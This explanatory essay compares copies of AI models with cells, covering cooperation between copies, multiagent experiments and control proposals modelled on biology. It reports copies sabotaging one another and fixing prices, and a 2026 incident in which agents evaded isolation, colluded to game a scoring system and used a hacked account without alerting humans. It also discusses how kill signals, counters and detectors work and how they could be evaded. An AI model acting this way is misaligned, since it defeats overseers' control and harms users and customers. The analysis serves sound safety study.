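Rainey compares AI to a transmissible cancer in one respect, since both arose inside an existing lineage and could become a separate one. He also warns that the lineage that starts a partnership may not end up controlling it. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and now depends on the nucleus, and humans could end up in a similar position. Hochberg is less troubled and points out that many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that humans and AI would not necessarily think as one even if they evolved as a unit.

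By the standard of West and colleagues, this transition has hardly begun. People can still have children without AI, and the interests of users, developers and AI systems often conflict. AI systems also change much faster than people. A developer that releases four versions a year will release 100 in 25 years, roughly one human generation. Selection among AI systems would therefore act much faster than selection among human–AI combinations, just as cells in a body can evolve many times faster than bodies.

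## Whether identical copies of an AI model cooperate like kin

The cells of a young body cooperate because they are clones, and two copies of an AI model can be even more alike than two cells. But the copies' identical weights do not guarantee that they will have the same goals or cooperate, because agents with the same weights can differ in nearly everything else.

### What two copies have in common

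*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, an essay on an AI safety forum, distinguishes several things that two agents may share.

| Shared feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Two copies of one model work for rival companies |
| Context, the text an agent is working from | A model writes some code and then criticises it in the same conversation |
| Memory | Two different models read and write the same notes |
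| Reward in training | Two different models take turns at a task, and the developer trains both on the joint result |
| Role in training | Two copies debate each other while a third acts as judge |

Agents can share weights and context without sharing a reward. In another of the essay's examples, one model plays three characters, red, blue and green, in a single text. All three have the same weights and context, but the developer rewards each one for its own score. Training then makes red better at raising red's score and does not directly reward it for helping green.

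Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, compares AI systems to Pando, an aspen grove in Utah. Its roughly 47,000 trunks are genetically identical and grow from one root system, so by some measures it is a single organism. But someone could cut down one trunk without felling the others, or plant a cutting far away. Whether Pando counts as one tree or many depends on the reason for asking, and the same is true of AI. Which agents have the same weights matters to someone worried about a hidden flaw. Someone worried about a joint plan would also need to know which agents share a memory.

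Cells in a body share a genome and also succeed or fail together, since a liver cell's genes can reach the next generation only if the body reproduces. But copies of a model may work for different customers, and one copy can succeed because another fails.

### Same weights, opposed goals

Suppose the buyer and seller of a car both use the same model to negotiate. The buyer instructs one copy to pay as little as possible, and the seller instructs the other to charge as much as possible, so every dollar one side gains comes from the other.

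Copies can come into conflict even if their instructions are identical. "Finish my task" refers to a different task for each copy that receives it, so if two copies need the same computer for the same hour, each has a reason to push the other aside. Philosophers call such goals indexical, because what they refer to depends on who has them. "Get all the tasks finished" is not indexical, so copies with that goal would have no conflict of interest. The weights alone don't determine which kind of goal an agent has, because the instructions supply part of it.

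Training can make a model better at beating its own copies. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself. Both sides used the same network, and each became better at defeating the other.

Being clones was not enough to make liver cells work for the body. Over many generations, selection also had to favour bodies whose cells did so. An AI model gets its weights from training, and if the developer rewards each run only for its own result, nothing in training favours weights that make one copy help another.

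Relatedness also depends on who else is in the population, because it measures how much more similar a partner is to an agent than a random member is. If every agent in a market runs the same model, a partner is no more likely than anyone else to have the same weights. Helping that partner can't make the model more common there, since every agent already runs it.

### Selection for self-sacrifice

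Selection could favour cooperation among copied minds, as it did among the cells of a body. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers software that emulates human brains closely enough to do almost any job. Because this software would be cheap to copy, he argues, selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applies the argument to intelligent programs in general and compares such groups to social insects.

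Suppose a company runs two versions of a model in separate groups of 100 copies. In each round, ten copies per group can either finish their own task or abandon it to save three other copies' tasks from failing. Copies of the first version always finish their own task, so 70 tasks succeed. Copies of the second always abandon it, so 90 succeed. If the company then runs each version in proportion to its completed tasks, the self-sacrificing version rises from 1 percent of all copies to half in about 18 rounds. A copy that gives up its task does not reduce its version's share in later rounds, because the company starts new copies from the saved weights. Similarly, sterile worker ants do not reproduce, but the queen passes on their genes.

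The outcome would change if the company selected differently. In mixed groups, copies of the first version would let others rescue their work and never help in return. If the company kept only the agents that had finished their own tasks, along with their memories, it would discard the ones that had made sacrifices.

Shulman thought superorganisms could increase the risk of overriding human values, but also make global coordination problems easier to solve. Hendrycks likewise expects kin selection to favour cooperation among similar AI systems, and sees this as a danger to humans, who have little in common with them.

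These are predictions about what selection would do given enough time. A developer could produce the same behaviour much sooner by rewarding a group of copies for their joint result. When copies cooperate, it is therefore important to know how their developer trained them.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

A separate argument for cooperation between copies requires neither kinship nor a history of selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, use a version in which a player can receive these payoffs:

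| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 |

Defecting brings one more point whatever the other player does. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 point instead of 3.

Now suppose that the other player is an exact copy with the same information. Both reason the same way and make the same choice, so they get 3 points each if they cooperate or 1 point each if they defect. A player that cares only about its own points should then cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for, supports the same conclusion, because a player's own cooperation is strong evidence that its copy cooperates too.

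Causal decision theorists reject the argument because they count only the effects an action causes. One player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns an extra point whatever the copy chooses. They can accept that two such copies will do badly, but will insist that neither could have done better by choosing differently.

AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same input may act differently. This weakens the argument only somewhat, because if both copies cooperate with probability *q*, each receives 1 + 2*q* points on average, which is highest when they always cooperate.

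Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour a cell that dies for another that will never help it in return. The argument from the prisoner's dilemma is weaker for such one-way sacrifices, because it applies to players in the same position. If one copy can give up its task to save another's, and both know which is which, they face different choices. Before they knew their roles, both might have favoured a rule that whichever copy could make the sacrifice should do so. A selfish copy that already knows it will lose has less reason to follow that rule.

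### Cooperation based on a similarity signal

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute about causation by having people choose programs to play the game for them. Each program receives one number that measures how different the two programs are, and cooperates if the number is at or below its threshold. In their example, the number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1.

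If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one person lowers their program's threshold to 0.9, that program defects in 20 percent of games, which raises its average score by 0.2 points. But the other program detects the difference and defects in 10 percent of games, which lowers the first program's average score by 0.3 points. Neither person can gain by lowering the threshold, so cooperation is stable even if both people reason causally.

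The researchers also prove that some signal of this kind can make any outcome stable if both players do at least as well as they could guarantee for themselves. Mutual defection is stable too, and it was the usual outcome when randomly initialized neural networks took turns learning the best response to each other. The networks partially cooperated only when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents.

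### Telling models that they are playing themselves

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether language models behave differently when told they are playing a copy of themselves. Each player received 10 points in each of 20 rounds and could put any number of them into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. With two players, each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 points while the pair together gained 0.6.

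In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or, falsely, itself. They also told some models to put the common good first and others to put their own points first. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions and stated opponent. The table shows how much a model's average contribution changed when the researchers said it was playing itself.

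| Model | Study 1, common good first | Study 1, own points first | Study 2, common good first | Study 2, own points first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, the label made models with selfish instructions more generous, but it made those told to put the common good first less generous. Long and Teplica tentatively suggest that the second group may have become wary of defection.

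The second study changed the wording, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name in every round. Across all the combinations of instructions, the largest average change fell from 4.2 points to 1.3, and some changes reversed direction, though Long and Teplica describe the effects as slightly less pronounced. So the way the researchers described the game seems to have mattered at least as much as the idea of playing a copy.

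In the third study, four real copies of one model played together with the same instructions, for 50 games per combination. When the researchers told them that they were playing themselves, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to put the common good first contributed as many as 2.5 more points per round. So did selfish copies of Qwen3, while selfish copies of Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant change. Overall, 7 of the 12 comparisons were significant.

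None of the three studies shows whether copies of a model cooperate better than different models do. No model played against a copy of itself in the first two studies, and every model did in the third, whichever label it received. A direct test would compare copies playing each other with different models playing each other, while telling both groups the same thing about their opponents.

### Similarity scores

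In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) replaced the simple label with a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar the other player was. They had nine models each play a single prisoner's dilemma ten times at each score. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

Six of the models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of games at 80 percent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o chose unpredictably throughout. Ten games per level is a small sample, but the differences between models are too large for chance to explain.

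In their written reasoning, the models treated their own payoff as important throughout and rarely showed concern for the players' total payoff, which suggests that most weren't trying to be kind. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96 percent of cases.

Even an agent that accepts this kind of reasoning can't decide what to do from the score alone. Suppose a model treats the score *p* as the chance that the other player makes the same choice. If it assumes that the other player otherwise does the opposite, cooperating is worth 3*p* in the game above and defecting is worth 4 − 3*p*, so it should cooperate when *p* is more than two thirds. If it assumes that the other player otherwise defects, as the models did more often, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1, so it should cooperate when *p* is more than one third.

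Some models also cooperated for weak reasons. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when the researchers told them only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise. An agent could exploit this by pretending to be similar, much as the eggs of parasitic Cape honeybees may escape policing by smelling like a queen's. Oesterheld and colleagues' scheme works only if the signal is credible.

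Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues cite a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other player to reason the same way, rather than on whether it was the same model. Superrationality would predict this result, which differs from cooperation through kinship because that depends on sharing the gene for helping.

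### Copies with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave three copies of a model four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each of several Claude models.

Copies of every model soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another. Some runs ended when one copy locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, often after recognising that their instructions conflicted.

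Some runs with Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview ended in a truce only after one copy had shut out the others and then let them back in. Every model faced copies of itself, so shared weights can't explain why some models made peace and others didn't. Anthropic suspects the difference is partly due to how well a model considers what others are trying to do.

Copies with a common goal still have to coordinate. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 copies of a model to build a computer game. A group of 80 copies of Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code, and 80 copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the game because the proposals often conflicted. Copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by each keeping to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose copies shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

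In another test, groups of four copies chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one member knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The copies had no conflict of interest, but they failed to share or use what each of them knew.

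### When every copy makes the same mistake

Agents that reason alike also tend to fail in the same ways. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 copies that started at the same time gave their code branch the same name. In another, copies had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity, and each kept requesting access many times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

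In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the copies could communicate, all of them settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which lowered their total reward. Superrational players should have foreseen this and cooperated. Similar reasoning makes copies more likely to choose the same action, but it doesn't ensure that they will choose a good one.

Correlated errors also make copies less useful as checks on each other. Suppose three agents review a piece of work and each misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of errors get past all three. If they always miss the same errors, 10 percent get past, and two of the reviewers add nothing. If half of each agent's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, about 5 percent get past.

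Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different backgrounds and come from different companies. But it still expects them to behave much more alike than humans do in the same situation.

### The copies that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved cooperation on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. It grew out of a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts with help from a researcher at Redwood Research for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

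OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that proved impossible, and they worked together to find a way to make the scoring system pass them anyway.

The agents shared discoveries freely. One gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger remaining budget. Others ran experiments that might produce information for the group but could make their own tasks fail, and some of their runs crashed or ended because of this. METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing, although agents preferred work that also helped with their own task.

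This resembles the self-sacrifice that Shulman predicted, but there are other explanations. Most of the agents had the same goal, and a general way to fool the scoring system would have helped them all. METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned gaining information about the scoring system or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

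Many of the volunteers also believed they had little to lose. Some had almost used up their budgets, and others thought the scoring system would disqualify them. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Hamilton's rule is satisfied even at low relatedness when the helper gives up almost nothing. Another agent, which was fairly confident of passing, abandoned a risky experiment because the danger to its own task outweighed the likely benefit.

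Training may also have caused the cooperation. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour. There was also no comparison group of unrelated models given the same tasks. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the same effort as copies of the research model, so the cooperation did not depend on identical weights. METR also warns that it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and that these agents often made mistakes. The incident shows that large numbers of copies can cooperate and take risks for each other, but not that they did so because they were copies.

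### Cooperation with people

Cooperation among copies can harm the people around them. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk in private, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. The sellers cooperated successfully, but their customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

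Copies can also end a conflict in a way that fails a user. After many of the conflicts over programming languages, the copies explained what had happened and asked for a human to step in. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which language performed best, and the copies that lost gave up the task their user had set.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reported problems to the other agents instead. Agents occasionally restrained each other. When one asked for permission to use a hacked account to email the owner of a private dataset, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea.

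Tumour cells that make useful substances for each other also cooperate, but at the body's expense. An AI agent that breaks a price-fixing agreement with its copies is a cheater if the cooperative system includes only the copies. But if the system also includes their customers, the agreement itself is the defection, and the agent that undercuts it helps the customers.

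## Proposed controls on AI copies modelled on cells and genomes

Computer scientists have borrowed defences from the body since at least 1994, when Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed detecting computer viruses in much the way that immune cells detect infections. Sterritt and Hinchey (2004), in *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, suggested that software agents should destroy themselves as some cells do. Two more recent papers apply such ideas to today's AI agents. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, pairs about 30 features of cells and tissues with parts of agent software. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, compares populations of self-copying agents with the cells of a body and asks how designers could control the agents.

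| Biological mechanism | Proposed AI counterpart | Who proposed it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed cell death | Software that stops unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue | Sterritt and Hinchey | In older software agents |
| Limits on cell division | Counters that stop an agent; caps on copying | Banu; Müller and colleagues | Counters have working code; caps on copying are untested |
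| Bottleneck and germline | Starting every copy from one checked version | Cadotte, in outline | Only a simulated agent with a separate germline |
| Policing | An "AI Leviathan" of cooperating systems | Hendrycks | No |
| Immune system | Detectors and memories of past attacks | Forrest and colleagues; several groups since 2025 | Yes, against hostile instructions |
| Fair meiosis | None known | | |
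| piRNA memory | None known | | |

A control named after one of these biological mechanisms may not work on AI copies, because each mechanism depends on particular features of cells or genes, and AI copies have only some of those features.

### Software that dies by default

Many healthy cells destroy themselves when their neighbours stop sending survival signals. In apoptotic computing, which is modelled on this process, an agent runs only as long as it receives a "stay alive" signal from the system that sent it out. According to the book chapter *Apoptotic Computing*, work on the idea began in 2002 and has focused on agents that manage computer systems and on swarms of small spacecraft. In one NASA design, a ruler craft would withdraw the signal from a worker that was damaged or disrupting the rest of the swarm.

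Sterritt distinguishes death by default from a weaker version, in which software runs until it receives an order to destroy itself. The order might never arrive, and an agent that learns could learn to ignore it. Death by default needs no such order, because an agent dies when it stops receiving signals to stay alive, but anyone who blocks those signals can kill healthy agents.

Ordinary faults can also shut down agents that need a regular signal to keep running. Suppose a signal is due every minute and one in 1,000 gets lost. An agent that stops after one missed signal has a 24 percent chance of lasting a day. If it stops only after three missed signals in a row, the chance of an accidental shutdown falls to about one in 700,000 per day, but a rogue agent runs for two minutes longer.

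Death by default suits AI copies better than cells in one respect, because a developer can save an agent's work and start a new copy, whereas a body that kills too many of its cells wears out.

Deciding which agents to shut down is harder. Cells have enzymes that detect broken DNA, which is a fairly reliable sign of trouble. An agent that has begun to defect may show no damage, since its weights can be identical to the original's. Banu compares apoptosis to shutting an agent down, for instance when it has used up its computing budget. A budget limit stops an agent caught in an endless loop, but not a defector that stays within its budget.

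Where the check runs also matters. A tumour cell needs a mutation to disable its self-destruct machinery, but an agent that can edit its own code could deliberately delete the check in one step. If the computer that runs the agent does the checking instead, the agent can't remove the check as easily, but a copy that reaches another computer escapes it.

### Counters and caps on copying

A cell's telomeres shorten at each division and its daughters inherit the shorter ones, so the limit on divisions applies to the whole line of descent. Banu pairs telomeres with an operation counter, which stops an agent after a set number of steps. Banu also proves that an agent can take at most *R*/*c* steps if every step uses at least an amount *c* of a budget *R* and nothing refills the budget. For example, a budget of 1,000 units and a minimum of 5 units per step allow at most 200 steps.

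Whether such a limit restrains copying depends on what the copies inherit:

- If each copy starts with a full budget, there is no limit, because an agent can carry on indefinitely by replacing itself.
- If copies inherit a count of generations, as cells inherit short telomeres, every line ends eventually. But with a limit of 50 generations and two copies per agent, the last generation could contain about a quadrillion agents.
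- If an agent has to divide its remaining budget among its copies, the 200 steps cover the agent and all its descendants together.

The shared budget is stricter than anything telomeres do. Bodies can manage with a looser limit because they have other controls on division.

Telomeres shorten as a cell divides, which limits how many times it can do so. Copying a file uses nothing up, so a similar limit on AI copies would require someone to build a counter and protect it from being reset. Most cancers have to switch telomerase back on to escape the limit, but a program with access to its own counter would need to change only one number.

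Programmers used counters and budgets long before anyone compared them to telomeres. Banu claims only that genes and agents have similar interfaces, and acknowledges that in some tests the biological design did no better than a naive one.

### Restarting from a checked version

A developer can test one version of an agent, start every new copy from it, and discard any changes the copies acquire while they work. This would combine a bottleneck with a separate germline. A harmful instruction that one agent picked up would disappear with that agent, much as a mutation in a skin cell disappears when the body dies.

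Cadotte lists both mechanisms among the ways bodies limit conflict between cells. He stresses that limiting how much a lineage multiplies is separate from limiting what it passes on. Like a tumour, a rogue agent could make thousands of copies of itself during a project, even if the developer never used any of them to start the next one.

Computers can restart a lineage far more exactly than bodies can. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) argues that a model which reproduces by copying its weight file can't evolve, because the copies don't vary. To study less exact reproduction, Hintze used small models that write out a 1,791-byte text. This text is both the program that trains the next model and the data that model learns to repeat, so errors in writing it act as mutations.

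In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies. All the others had errors that broke the program. Hintze then added about 1,000 bytes of comments, which the program ignores. One model made a harmless error in the comments, and all 20 of its offspring inherited it. Hintze also found that selection lowers the mutation rate in such lineages, and that language models, unlike organisms, can reduce their mutation rate to zero.

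Copying an agent's weights exactly is not enough to stop harmful habits from being passed on if copies also inherit stored memory, which can carry them. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents as "Lamarckian machines", after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. The paper presents this kind of inheritance as a benefit because each generation can build on the last. A developer who wants the full protection of a germline has to give up that benefit.

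*Machine Zygote* (2026) describes an artificial agent with a separate germline and soma, in which two parents contribute to an offspring before it learns anything. The researchers designed the four founders by hand and ran the whole study in simulation. It studies how traits pass from parents to offspring, so it offers little evidence that a germline would suppress cheaters.

In nature, a bottleneck also makes bodies of cheaters compete with bodies of cooperators. If a developer starts every copy from the same version, there are no rival groups to compare. The developer must then rely on tests instead of selection between groups, and tests can miss the rare failures that worry Müller and colleagues. Starting separate groups of agents from different versions would restore some of that comparison.

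### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks proposes a form of policing in which cooperating AI systems, with help from people, unite against any system that tries to exploit or dominate the others. He calls this group an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. He models it on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of early human groups, whose members banded together against would-be tyrants. Weapons helped them because a weak person could use one to kill a strong person.

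The arrangement works only if no member is stronger than all the others combined. If one system controls 55 percent of the computing power, the rest may be unable to stop it even if they all cooperate. A honeybee worker that lays eggs faces thousands of nestmates about as strong as she is. Hendrycks notes that power and wealth among humans, however, are often highly concentrated, and the same could happen among AI systems. He also doubts that AI systems would have anything comparable to weapons, since some may be very hard to destroy.

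Kinship also gives honeybee workers a reason to police one another, but AI systems have no such reason unless somebody gives them one. Developers could reward agents for stopping cheaters, but the agents might get more reward by cooperating with the cheaters. The agents in the Hugging Face incident rarely restrained one another.

Hendrycks recognises this danger and says the Leviathan can't be fully independent of humans. He thinks a group of systems with different goals would probably be safer than one powerful system. This is a reason not to build a Leviathan from copies of one model, because the copies would tend to miss the same things. In Frank's model, near-clones don't evolve policing. Engineers could install policing among copies anyway, but they would have to make sure the police didn't share the faults they were meant to detect.

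Keeping humans in the group may also be difficult. Hendrycks compares the relationship between humans and AI systems to the one between corals and the algae inside them, which give the coral as much as 90 percent of the organic material they make and receive shelter in return. People, however, would have little to offer advanced AI systems. Developers could build systems that function properly only if humans are doing well, but he expects AI systems to eventually evolve ways around such a requirement.

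### Artificial immune systems

Forrest and colleagues based their computer virus detector on the thymus, which destroys T cells that react to the body's own proteins. Their method generates random strings of bits and discards any that match the files it protects. The remaining strings become detectors. If one of them later matches part of a file, that file has changed.

If each detector has a chance *p* of matching a given change, the chance that *N* independent detectors all miss it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 1 percent and there are 300 detectors, that chance is about 5 percent. Each computer can generate its own detectors, so a virus that evades one set may not evade the next. The chance that a virus evades the detectors on all three of three computers is then about one in 8,000, compared with 5 percent if they all use the same set.

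Recent systems for language models rely more on memory. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a system that records a model's internal state as the model reads a request, compares it with stored states from harmless and harmful requests, and then adds the new case to its memory. *AgentAntibody* (2026) defends agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. In tests on three benchmarks with four underlying models, its memory improved both security and usefulness, and attacks succeeded less often as the system gained experience.

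These results are the best evidence for any of the counterparts in the table, because they reproduce the immune system's better response to a threat it has met before. AI may improve on biological immunity. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) proposes that agents share "vaccines", so one agent's experience can protect the others. It also adds barriers, comparable to skin, that keep an agent away from certain operations before it reasons about them.

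However, if all agents share the same memory, an attack that evades one will evade them all. Forrest and colleagues avoided this weakness by giving each computer its own detectors. A channel that delivers vaccines to every agent could also deliver a harmful instruction.

Immune systems also depend on a fairly stable difference between the body and everything else. A person's own proteins change little over a lifetime, but an agent's normal behaviour changes with every task, so false alarms are likely. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks but also flags 1 percent of harmless messages will be right in only about one alarm out of 100. Regulatory T cells limit such mistakes in the body, and Banu suggests lowering an agent's confidence in its alarms for the same purpose.

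Most of this work concerns prompt injection, which comes from outside, as a virus does. A copy that has started to cheat is more like a tumour, which consists of the body's own cells and is therefore harder to recognise. The copy has the same weights as its neighbours and writes in the same style. Success against prompt injection is encouraging for stopping instructions that spread between agents, but it is little evidence of how well an immune system would detect a cheating copy.

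### Defences without a counterpart

Banu's tables include immune receptors, telomeres and mitochondria, but neither fair meiosis nor piRNAs. There seems to be no developed proposal for either elsewhere.

Fair meiosis gives each version of a gene the same chance of being passed on, whatever the gene does. Developers do the opposite when they copy the agents that score best, and a cheater can manipulate its score. A closer counterpart to fair meiosis would be to choose at random among all agents that passed a minimum standard. An agent would then gain nothing by inflating its score beyond the standard, but developers would lose most of the benefit of choosing the best agents.

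The attack memories in artificial immune systems resemble piRNAs but work differently. When a transposable element inserts into a piRNA cluster, the cell makes piRNAs that silence copies already in the genome. A developer could imitate this by placing decoy files that no task requires in agents' shared memory. Any text that appeared in those files might be spreading without serving any task, and a program could then search for the same text elsewhere and disable it. The search would miss any copy that an agent had reworded.

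### Central control of copying

Müller and colleagues recommend controlling replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection so that it doesn't favour deception. They consider control of replication the most important of the three. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want this control to be centralised, in human hands, and "absolute and complete".

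No organ in the body decides whether each cell may divide. Cells respond to signals around them and to their own internal checks, and bodies survive a steady supply of mutant cells because several imperfect defences overlap. Müller and colleagues base their concern on this biology, but their main remedy comes from breeding.

A central control also has to cover every way of producing descendants. Cadotte lists copying, branching off from an existing system, starting another instance, moving to another computer, building a successor and passing on working notes. He compares gaps in this coverage to cancer, in which a cell lineage escapes controls on division, death, resources and location.

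Hintze expects that the size of current large models would make their covert spread easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms could change this. But controlling the largest models would not stop people from making small replicators. When Hintze asked nine leading models to write a self-replicating language model, five produced one whose offspring could also replicate. Two of seven smaller models with downloadable weights also succeeded. These replicators only copy themselves.

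### When every unauthorised line dies out

Cadotte shows that a population of unauthorised copies can grow even if every line within it is dying out. In his model, *H₀* permitted copies multiply by a factor *a* in each generation. Each also produces *c* unauthorised copies on average, and each unauthorised copy leaves *b* successors. If there are no unauthorised copies at the start, their expected number after *t* generations is

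*Uₜ* = *H₀c*(*aᵗ* − *bᵗ*)/(*a* − *b*)

Suppose that 1,000 permitted copies grow by 10 percent a generation (*a* = 1.1), that each yields 0.01 unauthorised copies, and that each unauthorised copy leaves 0.5 successors. The expected size of an unauthorised line halves every generation, so after ten generations it has less than a one in 1,000 chance of having any members left. The total nevertheless keeps rising:

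| Generation | Permitted copies | Unauthorised copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 10 |
| 10 | 2,594 | 43 |
| 20 | 6,727 | 112 |
| 50 | 117,391 | 1,957 |

New lines of unauthorised copies start faster than old ones disappear, because the permitted population that produces them is growing. The ratio of unauthorised to permitted copies settles at *c*/(*a* − *b*), or 1 to 60.

The formula also lets us compare remedies. Removing every unauthorised copy before it could reproduce would still leave about 1,067 in generation 50. Halving the rate at which permitted copies produce unauthorised ones would leave about 978. If the permitted population stayed at 1,000, there would be only 20. An adult body is closer to this last case, since its number of cells stays roughly constant.

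The model keeps *b* fixed, so unauthorised copies never get better at surviving, though real ones might. The unauthorised copies in all generations through the 50th total about 21,300. If one in 10,000 of them acquired a change that let it leave more than one successor, we would expect about two such changes, and either could start a line that grew without further arrivals.

Rana and Singh argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI system can evolve and requires such controls. They propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of weights, instructions, memories, tools and merged models. Release would depend on explicit conditions. For example, agents could not rent cloud computers by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision, and tests fixed in advance would have to show that they still shut down in unfamiliar situations.

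These conditions are clearer than a general demand for human control, but Rana and Singh give no figure for how often a rule may fail. Cadotte's model suggests some quantities to measure. Requiring each unauthorised copy to leave fewer than one successor would be too weak, because the population in the table would meet that threshold. Regulators would also need to know how fast permitted copies multiply and how often they produce unauthorised ones.

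### Selection for evasion

Müller and colleagues want control to be complete because they expect imperfect control to favour whatever escapes it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics and pests to pesticides. Tumours become resistant to drugs in the same way.

A stricter control on unauthorised AI copies leaves fewer of them, but resistant copies become the majority sooner. Suppose a control removes 90 percent of ordinary unauthorised copies in each round but only 10 percent of a rare variant that starts as one copy in a million. The variant becomes nine times as common relative to ordinary copies in each round and makes up most of the survivors after seven rounds. If the control removes 99 percent of ordinary copies and still only 10 percent of the variant, the variant makes up most of the survivors after four rounds.

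The possibility of evasion doesn't justify a weaker control. A population of 10,000 copies has only about a 1 percent chance of containing a variant that evades strict control, so such control is most useful while the population is small. Exact copies don't differ in how well they evade control, so evasion can evolve only through things that vary between copies, such as memories, instructions and modifications to the model.

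In bodies too, lineages can evolve ways around a constraint, and Cadotte notes that further constraints can evolve in response. But an AI lineage that survived outside its developer's control could keep the evasions it had gained, like a transmissible cancer and unlike an ordinary tumour, which dies with its host.

Tests can also select for evasion if developers keep the versions that pass. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that lowered its cars' emissions only during tests. He also cites Boehm's observation that societies have punished aggressive people for thousands of generations without eliminating aggression, because many aggressive people hide their tendencies when they might be caught. An AI agent that can recognise a test could likewise pass by hiding the behaviour that would make it fail.

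Developers might examine an AI system's internal beliefs to check that it reports them truthfully. Hendrycks thinks selection could defeat even a perfect check of this kind. An agent that wrongly believed its plan was safe would pass, so the agents that remained could be those that misjudged themselves. The biologist Robert Trivers similarly argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because it made them better at deceiving others.
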